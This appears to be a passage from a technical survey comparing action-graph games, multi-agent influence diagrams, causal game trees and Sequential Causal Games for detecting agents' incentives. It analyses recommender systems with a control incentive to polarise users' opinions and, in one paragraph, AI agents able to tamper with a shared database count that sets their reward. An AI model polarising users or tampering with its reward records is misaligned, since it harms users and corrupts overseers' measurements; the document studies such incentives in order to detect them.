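Defenders of payoff graphs can reply that game theorists have a standard way to model uncertain events as the moves of an extra player, usually called nature. Jiang and colleagues note that an analyst can convert any game with time or uncertainty into a one-shot game by creating one action for each policy in the original game.

In the recommender example, nature chooses the user's opinion, and its choice can depend on the post, so it has four plans. The table gives the number of clicks under each plan.

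| Nature's plan for the opinion | Means model: neutral, polarising | Side-effect model: neutral, polarising |
|---|---|---|
| match the post (the actual plan) | 5, 8 | 5, 8 |
| always moderate | 5, 5 | 5, 8 |
| always polarised | 8, 8 | 5, 8 |
| opposite of the post | 8, 5 | 5, 8 |

The two models now differ even in their graphs, because nature's plan affects the recommender's payoff only in the means model. An analyst can also calculate the nested counterfactual, which is the clicks from polarising posts given the opinion that neutral posts would have produced. In the "always moderate" row, these clicks come to 5 in the means model and 8 in the side-effect model. So the reply shows that a payoff table can hold the information needed for claims about control.

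However, the analyst has to supply that information. Nature always follows the first plan, so the analyst can't learn the payoffs in the other three rows from records of the recommender at work. Filling them in takes the same causal knowledge as drawing the arrows.

Even the enlarged table does not show whether the recommender has a control incentive on the user's opinion. In a third system, a coin toss determines the opinion, the posts have no effect on it, and polarised users click more. Clicks are $5+3X$, as in the means model, so the two systems have the same table and graph. Yet in the third system the recommender can't influence the opinion and has no control incentive on it. The systems differ only in nature's strategy, which is to match the post in the means model and to randomise between the two constant plans in the third system. In a causal diagram of the third system, the missing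 arrow from post to opinion rules out the incentive for any choice of numbers, whereas the payoff graph has an edge between nature and the recommender in both systems.

The model must also determine Nature's strategy. Nature has no goals, so if its payoffs are constant, every strategy is a best response and an equilibrium search may return any of them. Bayesian games solve this by drawing each agent's type with fixed probabilities, and *Bayesian Action-Graph Games* (Jiang and Leyton-Brown, 2010) provides a compact version. But a Bayesian game describes types only by their joint distribution. If interest in football and subscription are both types, the two football models have the same joint distribution and are therefore the same Bayesian game. To distinguish them, the analyst would have to replace one of these types with rules for how it responds to the other.

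There can also be too many plans to list. If an opinion with two possible values depends on ten yes-or-no features of what the user has seen, nature has $2^{1024}$ plans for it. This is why Jiang and colleagues call the conversion "of primarily theoretical interest". Splitting nature into one player per variable helps only in part. Suppose a post influences clicks through a chain of ten variables, each with two values and each depending only on the one before. A causal diagram needs two probabilities for each variable and two payoffs, or 22 numbers in total. If each variable is instead a player with four plans, the recommender's payoff depends on all ten players, and its payoff table has $2\cdot4^{10}$ entries, or about 2 million.

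Function nodes can avoid this problem. The analyst adds one function node per variable, which calculates the variable's value from the previous variable's value and nature's plan. The recommender's payoff then depends only on the last function node. This representation needs about 80 numbers. Jiang and colleagues calculate expected payoffs in such graphs by converting them to Bayesian networks. But the arrows between the function nodes run from each variable to the next one it influences, so the analyst has rebuilt the causal diagram inside the action graph.

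## Adding payoff locality to causal diagrams

An action graph that includes the variables between an action and a payoff contains a causal diagram. An analyst can also start from a causal game and add the counts of agents choosing each action, which keep action graphs small. If this works, the resulting model would support claims about control and still be small enough to store.

Graphical games need no adjustment, since each is already a trivial MAID whose utility tables have the same entries as its payoff tables.

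Action-graph games are harder to convert. In the last section's example, 20 agents choose from the same five actions, and the payoff of each action depends on how many agents choose each of three actions. Any agent can affect any other's payoff, so a direct MAID gives every utility node all 20 decisions as parents. Each node's table then has $5^{20}$ entries, or about 95 trillion, while the action graph stores the whole game in 7,700 payoffs.

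### Counter nodes

The direct MAID is so large because its tables record who chose each action, when the payoffs depend only on how many did. The analyst can add chance variables that hold the counts. A single node for the number of agents on action $\beta$ would not help, because it would also have 20 decisions as parents and a table with $5^{20}$ rows. The solution is to add up one agent at a time:

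$$C_{\beta,j}=C_{\beta,j-1}+[D_j=\beta],\qquad C_{\beta,0}=0,$$

where the bracket is 1 if agent $j$ chose $\beta$ and 0 otherwise. Each running count has at most two parents, the previous count and one decision. The table for $C_{\beta,j}$ has $5j$ rows, so the chain for one action has 1,050 rows and the chains for all five have 5,250.

Each agent then gets five utility nodes, one per action. The parents of the node for $\alpha$ are the agent's decision and the final counts on the three actions that matter to $\alpha$. The node's value is the agent's payoff if the agent chose $\alpha$ and 0 otherwise, so the five nodes add up to the agent's payoff. Each table has $5\cdot21^3=46{,}305$ entries, for a total of 4.6 million across all 100 utility nodes.

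Four-fifths of those entries are zeros, for cases where the agent chose a different action. Boutilier, Friedman and colleagues (2013; first published in 1996) avoid this kind of repetition in *Context-Specific Independence in Bayesian Networks* by storing a probability table as a tree. The tree branches on one parent first, then on another only where that parent still makes a difference. In their first example, a variable has three yes-or-no parents, $U$, $V$ and $W$, but $V$ and $W$ matter only when $U$ is false, so the tree needs five probability distributions instead of the full table's eight. A tree for one of the utility nodes above branches first on the agent's decision. Four branches end immediately in a zero, and the fifth leads to the $21^3$ combinations of counts.

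| Way of storing the game | Payoff entries |
|---|---|
| direct MAID | $1.9\times10^{15}$ |
| MAID with running counts | 4.6 million |
| MAID with running counts and trees | 0.93 million |
| action graph | 7,700 |

The MAID is still larger than the action graph, mostly because it repeats the same payoffs for every agent and includes impossible combinations of counts. But its size no longer grows exponentially with the number of agents. Doubling the number of agents to 40 would multiply the second row by about 15, and the first by nearly $2\times10^{14}$.

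### Games with several rounds

Counting is even more useful when agents move in sequence, because it also reduces what they have to observe. In the main example of *Temporal Action-Graph Games*, twenty cars approach a three-lane tollbooth in four waves of five. The drivers in a wave choose their lanes at the same time, after seeing how many cars are already in each lane. A driver's payoff falls with the number of cars that chose the same lane earlier or at the same time.

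In a direct MAID, the utility node of a driver in the last wave has 20 decisions as parents, so its table has about 3.5 billion entries. If the driver's information edges came from the 15 earlier decisions, the decision rule would cover $3^{15}$ cases, or about 14 million. If only the number of cars in each lane matters, 15 cars can fill three lanes in just 136 ways.

A temporal action-graph game represents this as a series of action-graph games on the same actions, with counts that accumulate from one round to the next. It also includes chance variables, and an agent may observe any of the counts, chance variables or decisions from earlier rounds. The tollbooth game needs 150 payoffs, one for each combination of lane, wave and possible number of cars in that lane.

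The paper proves that any MAID can be written as a temporal action-graph game of about the same size. Every temporal action-graph game can in turn be translated into a MAID in three steps:

1. Add a chance node for the count on each action in each round.
2. Add a chance node for the payoff that each action yields in each round.
3. Give each decision a utility node that picks out the payoff of the chosen action.

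All the added chance nodes are deterministic. This first translation can be exponentially larger than the original because each count has every relevant decision as a parent. The paper keeps the size polynomial by using running counts, adapted from a method by Heckerman and Breese. Hammond and colleagues are right that temporal action-graph games are more compact than MAIDs for games with anonymity or context-specific payoffs, but a MAID can recover most of the saving if the analyst adds the right nodes.

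The added nodes can also represent knowledge that depends on earlier actions. In a second example, two ice cream vendors set up on a beach each day. Each can see existing stands only near home, so whether one vendor sees the other's stand depends on where the other set up. Neither including nor omitting an information edge between their decisions would be correct in every case. Information edges from the counts of stands at places near each vendor's home correctly represent what that vendor knows.

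A small diagram doesn't guarantee fast calculations. The paper compares the running times of three ways to compute expected payoffs for 100 random strategy profiles, on machines with 2 GB of memory. The first applies a standard Bayesian-network algorithm to the direct translation, and the second applies it to the version with running counts. The third, the paper's own algorithm, works forward through the rounds and keeps only the probabilities of the current counts and a few other variables that later rounds depend on.

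| Game | Direct translation | Running counts | Round-by-round algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| tollbooth, 5 cars per wave | out of memory above 1 wave | out of memory above 5 waves | ran with 20 waves |
| tollbooth, 3 waves | out of memory above 3 cars per wave | out of memory above 6 | no memory limit reported |
| beach, 4 places, 2 vendors a day | out of memory above 3 days | out of memory above 4 | ran with 15 days |

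With 14 waves, the round-by-round algorithm took 1,279 seconds, about as long as the second method took with 5 waves. After 14 waves, the 70 cars can be distributed across the lanes in only 2,556 ways, so the list of probabilities stays short. These times are for evaluating given strategies, and the paper does not report any for finding equilibria.

Counts have also made it possible to plan among much larger groups. *Individual Planning in Agent Populations* computes a plan for a police force that faces more than 1,000 protesters at three sites, where only the numbers of peaceful and disruptive protesters matter. The computation took about six hours, with some sampling to limit the possible observations. The largest earlier comparable result had five agents. But the method finds the best plan for one agent against fixed models of the others, so it does not solve the game.

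### The cost of finding an equilibrium

Splitting a game into parts can make an equilibrium easier to compute. Koller and Milch draw a *relevance graph*, with an arrow from one decision to another if an agent needs to know the rule for the second to choose the rule for the first. They group decisions that depend on one another in a loop into *components* and solve the components one at a time, starting with those that don't rely on any others. This gives an equilibrium of the whole game if the agents have perfect recall.

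Koller and Milch test the method on a road that reaches plots of land from north to south. When the road reaches a plot, its owner decides what to build, knowing some private information about the land and what stands immediately to the north on both sides of the road. An owner needs to predict the buildings across the road and directly to the south, so each component contains only the two owners who face each other. They solved a game with 34 owners in about 1 hour and 21 minutes. The game tree has $3^{68}$ endpoints, or about $3\times10^{32}$.

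Counter nodes can reveal such components. Neither paper applies the method to the tollbooth, but the result follows from the tollbooth's diagram. No driver's payoff depends on later cars, and once drivers have seen the counts, they don't need to know how each earlier driver chose. Each wave is therefore a component. For each set of counts that a wave might see, the analyst solves a simultaneous game with five drivers and $3^5=243$ outcomes. There are $1+21+66+136=224$ of these games, all small enough for a standard solver.

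The beach game doesn't split into components this way. Payoffs come at the end, so early vendors have to predict where later ones will go. Later vendors can't see the whole beach, so they have to know how earlier ones chose. All the decisions depend on one another, so solving by components doesn't help.

The continuation method from the last section can still help within a component. Blum and colleagues tested it on graphical games laid out as roads, rings and square grids, with three actions per agent. It found equilibria accurate to about $10^{-12}$ in games with up to 45 agents, which no exact method had been able to solve. An earlier approximate method left average errors of 0.01 to 0.03 when payoffs were random numbers between 0 and 1. The continuation method was faster than the approximate one on grids and on rings of up to 20 or 30 agents, but slower on larger rings. In 29% of the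 test games, it had to restart from a new random point, on average 2.2 times.

For MAIDs, Blum and colleagues chose games whose relevance graph is a single component, so that splitting the game could not help. These were chains of 2 to 21 agents and a two-stage building game with up to nine landowners. The largest building game has 26 decision and chance nodes and a game tree with about 67 million endpoints. Methods that work on the tree needed too much time and memory for the larger games. In both the graphical games and the MAIDs, the time per step grew roughly with the cube of the game's size.

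Finding one equilibrium doesn't show that an incentive is present in *every* equilibrium. Blum and colleagues prove that deciding whether a graphical game has more than one equilibrium is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in all cases, even if each payoff involves at most five agents with two actions each. They also ran their method ten times on each of ten ring games of each size. New runs soon stopped finding new equilibria in the small games, but almost every run found more in the large ones. An analyst who checked the incentive in each equilibrium found this way in a large game would have no reason to think the list was complete.

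### The cost of an incentive test

The graphical tests for incentives need neither payoffs nor an equilibrium. The test for a control incentive is a search for a path, and the test for value of information is a single d-separation check. Koller and Milch cite the Bayes-Ball algorithm, which finds every decision relevant to a given one in time proportional to the number of nodes.

With running counts, the tollbooth diagram has 140 nodes and about 280 arrows. A path search needs to follow each arrow only once or twice, so a person could do it by hand. A missing path rules out a control incentive in every equilibrium. The continuation method can't do this unless it finds all the equilibria.

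### When nearly every arrow is present

The tests take little work because they use only the arrows, so they are informative only if some arrows are missing. Suppose an agent makes a single decision, and every variable has an arrow to every later one. By the theorems of Everitt and colleagues, the diagram admits value of information and a response incentive for every variable before the decision, and a control incentive for every variable between the decision and the utility. From these results, the analyst learns only the order of the variables.

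Games with action-graph payoff locality easily produce diagrams in which the tests rule out very little, because any agent can affect any other in some circumstances. Counter nodes help when agents have different options. If a vendor is licensed only for the west end of the beach, no arrow runs from the count at the east end to that vendor's utility. The test can then rule out an interest in how many rivals are at the east end, which it could not do if the diagram showed only the rivals' decisions. But if the vendor may set up anywhere, every count has an arrow to one of the vendor's utility nodes, and the tests still rule out very little.

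The underlying problem is that an arrow stays in the diagram even if it matters only some of the time. Suppose a company runs a recommender in two modes, and the system observes which mode is active.

- In *live* mode, posts can change the user's opinion, but the reward comes from a fixed click model that takes no account of later opinions.
- In *test* mode, the reward is the number of clicks from a simulated user, which depends on that user's opinion. The opinion follows a script that the posts can't affect.

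The diagram needs an arrow from posts to opinion for live mode and one from opinion to reward for test mode, so it contains the path *posts* → *opinion* → *reward*. It therefore admits a control incentive on the opinion, meaning that some choice of numbers for the diagram would produce one. But every such choice contradicts the description of the two modes, because the opinion doesn't affect the reward in live mode and the posts don't affect the opinion in test mode.

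Storing the tables more compactly doesn't solve this. Boutilier and colleagues also show how to turn a tree into extra nodes. For example, suppose a yes-or-no variable depends on $B_1$ and $B_2$ when $A$ is true and on $B_3$ and $B_4$ when $A$ is false. They replace its 32-row table with one node for each case, each with a four-row table, and a selector node that copies the right one. They point out that the new graph does not show the context-specific independences, because these lie in the selector's rule. If we split opinion and reward by mode in this way, a path still runs from the posts to the live opinion, the opinion selector, the test reward and then the reward selector.

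A better remedy is to check each context separately. Boutilier and colleagues call an arrow *vacuous* in a context if it makes no difference there. For each context, they delete the vacuous arrows and apply d-separation to what remains. They prove that any independence found this way holds in that context, and that no test using only the graph and the list of vacuous arrows could find more. They designed this for probabilities, but the same idea works for control incentives if the decision can't affect which context obtains. In that case, if no context leaves a path from the decision through $X$ to utility, there is no control incentive on $X$, because the nested counterfactual holds the circumstances fixed and so compares two outcomes in the same context. In the recommender example, deleting the vacuous arrows breaks the path in both modes.

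The condition matters because in an action graph, the context is usually the agent's own action. Suppose a recommender shows either news or music to a moderate user, and only news polarises the user. News gets 4 clicks whatever the user's opinion, while music gets 5 clicks from a moderate user and 8 from a polarised one. Music is the best choice, and it would get 8 clicks instead of 5 with the opinion that news would have produced, so the system has a control incentive on the opinion by the definition of Everitt and colleagues. An analyst who checked action by action would miss this incentive, because after news the opinion makes no difference to clicks, and after music it stays moderate. The incentive is a technicality for a single post, since the system can't show both, but a system that posts every day could polarise users with news and then show them music.

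Checking contexts also adds work, since ten yes-or-no context variables can produce 1,024 contexts. The analyst must also know which arrows are vacuous in each context, so the diagram alone is no longer enough, although the test still doesn't need exact payoffs or an equilibrium.

### Control incentives on a count

Counter nodes create their own difficulty because an agent's action changes the count by definition. Suppose a driver at the tollbooth can join lanes that will hold 3, 5 and 4 other cars, and the payoff is minus the number of cars in the chosen lane. The driver joins the first lane and gets −4. If the driver had joined another lane, the first would have held only three cars, and the payoff for choosing the first lane, calculated with that count, is −3. Because these payoffs differ, the driver has an instrumental control incentive on the count in the first lane. But this incentive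 arises only because the driver's own car adds to the count, and it doesn't suggest that the driver can influence where others go.

The test also allows for a control incentive on the counts in the other two lanes, but the driver has no such incentive because those counts don't affect the payoff from the first lane.

To find out whether an agent gains by influencing *others*, the analyst should count only the others. A single extra chain, running backwards from the last agent, is enough for all the agents. The number of others choosing an action is the forward count just before the agent plus the backward count just after. In the example with 20 agents and five actions, this adds about 13,000 rows to the 4.6 million entries.

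At the tollbooth, no path runs from a driver's decision to the number of other cars that affect that driver's payoff, so the test now rules out the incentive. On the beach, the test can still find one. Suppose Ann sets up on Monday, and Bob chooses on Tuesday after seeing where she is. A vendor earns 3 alone in the west or 2 alone in the east, and each earns 1 if they share a place. Ann goes west, so Bob goes east. If Ann had gone east, Bob would have gone west, and with a rival there, her western stand would earn 1 instead of 3. Ann therefore has a control incentive on the number of rivals in the west, and it reflects real influence because her early arrival keeps Bob away.

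It must also be clear what changing a count from outside would mean. If four cars are in a lane, nobody can change their number to three without moving a car, so intervening on the count alone is impossible. A payoff can instead depend on a recorded count. Suppose several hundred AI agents each earn a reward that depends on how many of them a shared database lists as having finished a task. Someone can change the database entry without any agent finishing the task, so the diagram needs separate nodes for the true count and the recorded count. If an agent can write to the database, the diagram has a path from its decision through the recorded count to its reward that bypasses the true count, and the control incentive on the recorded count is an incentive to tamper with it.

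## Giving game trees and sequential models a causal meaning

Game trees can easily represent dependencies that hold only in some contexts, because each context is a separate branch. Researchers have also given game trees a causal interpretation, so influence diagrams are not the only models that support statements about control. This interpretation can be used to answer some of the questions that causal games answer.

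### Interventions on a tree

Once every agent has fixed a strategy, each branch of a game tree has a probability, and the tree becomes a *probability tree*. Each node is a possible state of the process, and its branches lead to the states that can come next. *Algorithms for Causal Reasoning in Probability Trees* (Genewein, McGrath and colleagues, 2020) gives procedures for answering questions about such trees at all three of Pearl's levels.

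For example, suppose two automated news accounts, A and B, each publish one story about either politics or sport. A coin toss decides which account goes first. The first account picks each topic with probability ½. The second picks the same topic as the first with probability 0.9 and the other topic with probability 0.1.

- **Association.** If A's story is about politics, how likely is B's to be about politics? Delete every path on which A's story is about sport, and scale up the remaining paths across the whole tree. The answer is 0.9.
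- **Intervention.** What if someone makes A publish a story about politics? Find every node at which the next step settles A's topic. There is one such node if A goes first and two if B does. At each of them, delete the branch to sport and scale up the other branch at that node only. B then writes about politics with probability 0.9 if A goes first and ½ if B does, which makes 0.7 overall.
- **Counterfactual.** Both stories were about sport. Would B's have been about politics if A's had been? Update the tree on what happened, make the change to A's story, and restore the original probabilities at every node after the change. Either account may have gone first, with equal probability. If A did, B switches to politics with probability 0.9. If B did, its story came before the change and stays the same. The answer is 0.45.

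An ordinary causal diagram with one node for each account's story cannot represent this process, because the arrow between the nodes would have to point one way after heads and the other way after tails. Using "first story" and "second story" as the variables gives the arrow a single direction. But then making A write about politics means intervening on either "first story" or "second story", depending on the coin. Genewein and colleagues allow such context-dependent interventions directly.

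A tree can also represent the difference between the two recommenders from earlier sections. The analyst draws the user's opinion as a chance node after each post and keeps both branches, including the one with probability zero. The endpoints then give the clicks for every combination of post and opinion, so the analyst can compute the nested counterfactual and find that only the means model has a control incentive.

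### Which nodes are the same variable

Intervening on a game tree requires knowing which nodes represent the same choice, but the definition of a game tree does not include this information. In the job-market game, the worker's choice about university takes up two nodes, one for each temperament, so an intervention that sends everyone to university has to change both.

Hammond and colleagues call a group of nodes that stands for one real variable an *intervention set*. It may contain chance nodes, information sets of a single agent, or endpoints. The grouping has to satisfy three conditions:

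- all the nodes in a group have the same number of branches;
- no path through the tree meets the same group twice;
- every path to a node in a group passes through the same earlier groups.

An intervention replaces the probabilities at every node in a group. As in a causal game, the analyst applies an announced intervention before solving the game and a secret one after.

The groups also determine how to turn the tree into a MAID. The procedure merges each group into one variable, draws arrows to it from all earlier variables, and removes the arrows into a decision from any variable whose value the agent doesn't know. It then splits the endpoints into one utility node per agent. An analyst who doesn't know which nodes belong together can put each in its own group. The resulting MAID is still equivalent to the tree but can be much larger.

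This procedure, as Hammond and colleagues outline it, seems to leave more arrows than an analyst would draw by hand. In the job-market game, the firm's utility would keep an arrow from *university*, although the firm does not care about degrees. Removing that arrow requires comparing the payoffs at the tree's endpoints. So a MAID made mechanically from a tree may rule out few incentives, even when one drawn from knowledge of the situation would rule out many.

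### Limits of the causal reading

Hammond and colleagues find three shortcomings in trees as causal models.

First, a tree puts all the variables on a path in a single order, and an intervention can only make a variable depend on earlier ones. Suppose two firms set their prices at the same time, and the tree shows the first firm's choice first. An analyst can use this tree to study a rule that makes the second firm match the first firm's price, but has to redraw it to study a rule that makes the first firm match the second's. In a diagram, the analyst can represent either rule by adding one arrow.

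Second, some variables have no value on some paths. In the prospecting game, for example, if the prospector has lost the option to drill, there is no answer to what would have happened had they drilled. This is partly an advantage, because a diagram would need a dummy decision on those paths.

The third shortcoming is the most serious for claims about incentives. Counterfactual answers can depend on which tree the analyst draws, even if the trees give the same probabilities. Suppose we redraw the news accounts' tree so that a chance node at the top determines whether the second account will copy the first. The observational and interventional answers are still 0.9 and 0.7. But when both stories are about sport, we now learn that the second account was going to copy. If A went first, B would certainly have switched to politics, so the counterfactual answer is ½ instead of 0.45.

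Neither answer is wrong in itself. In the first tree, copying happens afresh in the altered world, while in the second it is already settled and the change doesn't affect it. Hammond and colleagues remedy this by moving all chance to the top of the tree and letting agents choose only deterministic plans below it. This does for trees what a structural causal model does for diagrams.

An analyst can also learn little from a tree before the numbers are available. The tree's order shows that a decision cannot affect what comes earlier on the same path. But the recommender's tree has the same shape in the means and side-effect models, with the opinion after the post and before the clicks, so only the payoffs show whether the opinion matters.

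### Merging branches with the same future

The chain event graphs that Thwaites and Smith use for asymmetric games show some of these equalities. Two chance nodes are in the same *stage* if they have the same possible next outcomes with the same probabilities. Two nodes are in the same *position* if their entire futures match. The analyst merges nodes that share a position and gives the same colour to nodes that share a stage. The graph is causal if it remains valid when someone manipulates a variable. Thwaites and Smith consider this a natural assumption for players' own decisions.

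Their main example is a game between the provider of a website that radicalises vulnerable people and a government department. A visitor posts on the site or contacts a radical group. The provider then contacts the visitor or the group, and the department either poses as a sympathiser or shuts the site down. The visitor may notice being watched. The radical group then either cuts contact with the provider or works more closely with it. Next, the provider posts false information, and the department decides whether to arrest the visitor, who may reveal that the information is false.

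| Outcome | Provider's payoff | Department's payoff, as the provider estimates it |
|---|---|---|
| the group cuts contact | −10 | 10 |
| the group cooperates, and the visitor exposes the false information | 10 | 0 |
| the group cooperates, and the department believes the information | 30 | 10 |

There are eight steps with two options each, so the full tree has 256 endpoints. Thwaites and Smith work backwards from the end. They delete any node whose branches all lead to the same place, and merge a player's decision nodes when what follows them is identical. If the group cuts contact, nothing that follows affects either payoff, so they delete all the later nodes on those branches. The final graph has 14 decision and chance nodes and three endpoints.

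The graph shows that neither player needs to know how the visitor first behaved or whether the visitor noticed being watched. An influence diagram can show this too, but not that the later decisions matter only if the group cooperates. The chain event graph reflects the provider's view of the department's payoffs, and Thwaites and Smith point out that the department might end up with a different graph.

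The same method handles the recommender that runs in two modes, whose ordinary diagram wrongly suggests a control incentive on the opinion. In live mode, both opinions lead to the same reward, so the opinion node disappears. In test mode, the opinion has the same probabilities after either post, so the two opinion nodes share a stage. One graph shows that the system cannot gain through the opinion in either mode. Thwaites and Smith do not present this as an incentive test, and using it as one requires knowing which probabilities and payoffs are equal. It would also need care where the agent's own action selects the context, as in the news and music example.

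### Equilibria in translation

Converting a game between a tree and a diagram preserves trembling-hand perfect equilibria as well as Nash equilibria. Hammond and colleagues prove this by pairing each strategy in the tree with the diagram policies that match it in every situation that can arise, and showing that each agent's expected utility is the same under both.

That guarantee doesn't cover incentives. Hammond and colleagues' software uses an efficient conversion that first averages out every chance variable that no agent observes. For the recommender, this removes the user's opinion and leaves only the two payoffs that both models share, which aren't enough to identify the control incentive.

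Subgame perfection changes slightly in translation. A *subgame* is a part of the game that agents can solve on its own, and subgame perfection requires an equilibrium in every one. In a tree, a subgame starts at one node, contains everything after it, and may not split an information set. This works well when the agent who moves can see what has happened. In a version of the deterrence game in *Graphical Models for Decision-Making*, the adversary sees whether the deterring side is committed to retaliating. The payoffs, with the deterring side's first, are:

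| | Attack | Refrain |
|---|---|---|
| Committed | −1000, −1000 | 1, −1 |
| Bluffing | −1, 1 | 0, 0 |

In one Nash equilibrium, the deterring side bluffs because the adversary would attack whatever it saw. But the adversary would lose 1000 instead of 1 by attacking a committed opponent, so subgame perfection rules out this threat. That leaves a single equilibrium, in which the deterring side commits and the adversary would attack only if the deterring side bluffed.

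The tree's definition of a subgame fails when the agent who moves cannot see something that makes no difference to it. In the job-market variant where the firm cares only about degrees, the system doesn't see temperament, so its information sets join the hard-working and lazy branches. Every smaller part of the tree splits one of these sets, so the tree has no proper subgames. Hammond and colleagues find three proper parts in the diagram, each yielding two subgames. One part contains everything except *temperament*.

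For example, suppose the firm gets 3 for hiring a graduate, −1 for rejecting one, −2 for hiring a non-graduate and 0 for rejecting one. The worker's payoffs stay as before. In one Nash equilibrium, the system would reject everybody, so nobody studies and everyone gets 0. The system's policy of rejecting graduates doesn't lower its payoff because there are none. The tree's version of subgame perfection doesn't rule out this equilibrium, but the diagram has a subgame that starts after a worker gets a degree, and there the system does better by hiring. In the diagram's only subgame-perfect equilibrium, everyone studies and gets a job, which gives the worker an expected payoff of 3½ and the firm a payoff of 3.

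The choice also affects the worker's incentives. If the system rejects everybody, being treated as a graduate makes no difference to the worker, so the worker has no control incentive on the hiring decision. In the other equilibrium, a hard-working graduate gets 4 but would get −1 if treated as a non-graduate, so the worker does have one.

Analysing the game as a tree leads to the same conclusion by a different route. If workers occasionally enrol by mistake, the system strictly prefers to hire them, so trembling-hand perfection rules out the equilibrium in which it rejects everybody. Game theorists have studied refinements far more thoroughly on trees than on causal games, and Hammond and colleagues recommend trees for the more exotic ones. In 2023 they listed adapting perfect Bayesian equilibrium and sequential equilibrium, two standard refinements for games with hidden information, to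 causal games as future work.

### Sequential Causal Games

A recent framework starts from structural causal models instead of adding causal meaning to trees. Maiti and Bareinboim (2026), in *Sequential Causal Games*, also call their models causal games, although their definition differs from that of Hammond and colleagues. They claim that the framework strictly generalises extensive-form games, Markov games and MAIDs. (A Markov game is a game in which the agents' actions move a shared state from one step to the next.)

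The main new element is that each agent has a natural action, a kind of instinct, which a fixed mechanism in the model produces. The agent can act in three ways:

- follow the instinct;
- ignore it and choose an action based on what it observes, as game theory usually assumes;
- notice the instinct, then choose an action that may depend on it. Maiti and Bareinboim call this a *counterfactual strategy*.

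They illustrate the difference with a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, each prisoner's circumstances are unfavourable with probability 0.6, and neither prisoner observes them. The circumstances affect both the payoffs and the prisoners' instincts. In one environment, a prisoner's instinct is to cooperate when circumstances are favourable and defect when they are not. In the other, the instinct is the opposite. The two environments are identical for prisoners who ignore their instincts.

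The table gives the average payoffs per round, with the first-named player's first. Tit-for-tat means copying the opponent's previous move.

| Strategies | Accurate instincts | Reversed instincts |
|---|---|---|
| tit-for-tat against tit-for-tat | −1, −1 | −1, −1 |
| tit-for-tat against always defecting | −1.9, −1.9 | −1.9, −1.9 |
| tit-for-tat against following instinct | −3.56, −0.08 | −1.56, −4.28 |
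| always defecting against following instinct | −2.4, 0 | 0, −8.9 |
| both following instinct | 0, 0 | −2.4, −2.4 |

The appendix gives one of these payoffs as 0.08 instead of −0.08, which is probably a slip. Prisoners who follow their instincts do better than with either standard strategy if the instincts are accurate, but very badly if they are reversed. Two prisoners with reversed instincts would get 0 each by doing the opposite of what their instincts suggest, because they would then behave exactly like the prisoners with accurate instincts.

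The second experiment uses Kuhn poker, a simplified game with two players and three cards. Each player puts in one chip, receives one card and bets in a single round. Maiti and Bareinboim add body language that signals the opponent's card correctly 80% of the time. Players who use this signal win steadily against players who follow the standard equilibrium strategy. This is unsurprising, because the equilibrium strategy takes no account of the signal. The results appear only as a graph of cumulative winnings, without an average gain per hand.

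### Choosing whether to use instinct

Against opponents whose strategies are fixed, a counterfactual strategy can never do worse than an ordinary one, since the agent can always ignore its instinct. But when opponents know that an agent can use its instinct, they may respond in a way that leaves it worse off, as in the coin game, where a visible source of information hurt the agent who had it. Maiti and Bareinboim therefore let agents choose how they will reason before they play:

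1. List the types of strategy that each agent may commit to, such as instinct only or counterfactual strategies.
2. For each combination of types, solve the game with the agents restricted to them, and enter the payoffs in a table.
3. Find a Nash equilibrium of this table.
4. Let each agent use any type that it chooses with positive probability in that equilibrium, and solve the game again.

The result is a *Causal Nash Equilibrium*. Maiti and Bareinboim argue that one always exists in games of finite length under standard assumptions such as perfect recall. They also prove that if the equilibrium in step 3 is deterministic, no agent would gain by switching types, but this follows almost directly from the definition.

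The second step is ambiguous when the restricted game has several equilibria. In the job-market game, the worker's payoff could be 5, 4 or 3½. The table can hold only one of these values, so the answer depends on which equilibrium the analyst picks, and the definition gives no rule for picking one.

### Is the framework strictly more general?

Maiti and Bareinboim prove that for any extensive-form game, their framework contains two models that both match the game exactly when agents ignore their instincts, but following instinct gives a lower payoff than the Nash equilibrium in one model and a higher payoff in the other. They illustrate this with matching pennies, where each player picks heads or tails and the equilibrium payoff is 0. The first player's instinct is a hidden coin toss, and that player receives an extra ½ for matching it and −½ for not matching it. Any choice made without regard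 to instinct matches half the time, so the bonus averages zero. Following instinct always matches, so the average payoff is ½, or −½ if the signs are reversed.

The paper's theorem for Markov games has the same form, but its proof gives a strict difference only if the equilibrium involves randomising, a limitation stated in a footnote. The paper has no theorem for MAIDs.

The result shows that a game tree without instincts does not determine the payoff from following them, but it doesn't show that trees or MAIDs cannot represent instincts. An analyst can add the hidden circumstances and the instinct to a MAID as chance variables, with arrows from the circumstances to the instinct and to the payoffs, and an information edge from the instinct to the decision. Copying the instinct, ignoring it and acting on it in some other way are then ordinary policies. Maiti and Bareinboim fairly criticise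 the edges of MAIDs for lacking causal meaning, but Hammond and colleagues had already removed that limitation.

The framework can also represent games more compactly than trees. In a game of $n$ rounds with a two-valued state, the model's size grows in proportion to $n$, while the tree's grows exponentially. Maiti and Bareinboim prove that any finite game tree has an equivalent model in their framework that is at most a constant factor larger, if the model's probability tables are stored as trees. MAIDs are compact in much the same way.

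### Testing for incentives

Sequential Causal Games gives no graphical test for value of information, response incentives or control incentives. Its diagrams can contain hidden common causes, shown as two-headed arrows, but the single-agent tests of Everitt and colleagues assume independent background factors. To use those tests, an analyst has to draw each hidden common cause as a chance variable.

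In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this is enough to apply the value-of-information test to one prisoner in one round, with the other's policy fixed. An open path runs from the instinct back to the circumstances and on to the payoff, so the diagram admits value of information for the instinct. But the diagram is the same in both environments, so an analyst needs the probabilities to tell whether the prisoner should follow the instinct or do the opposite.
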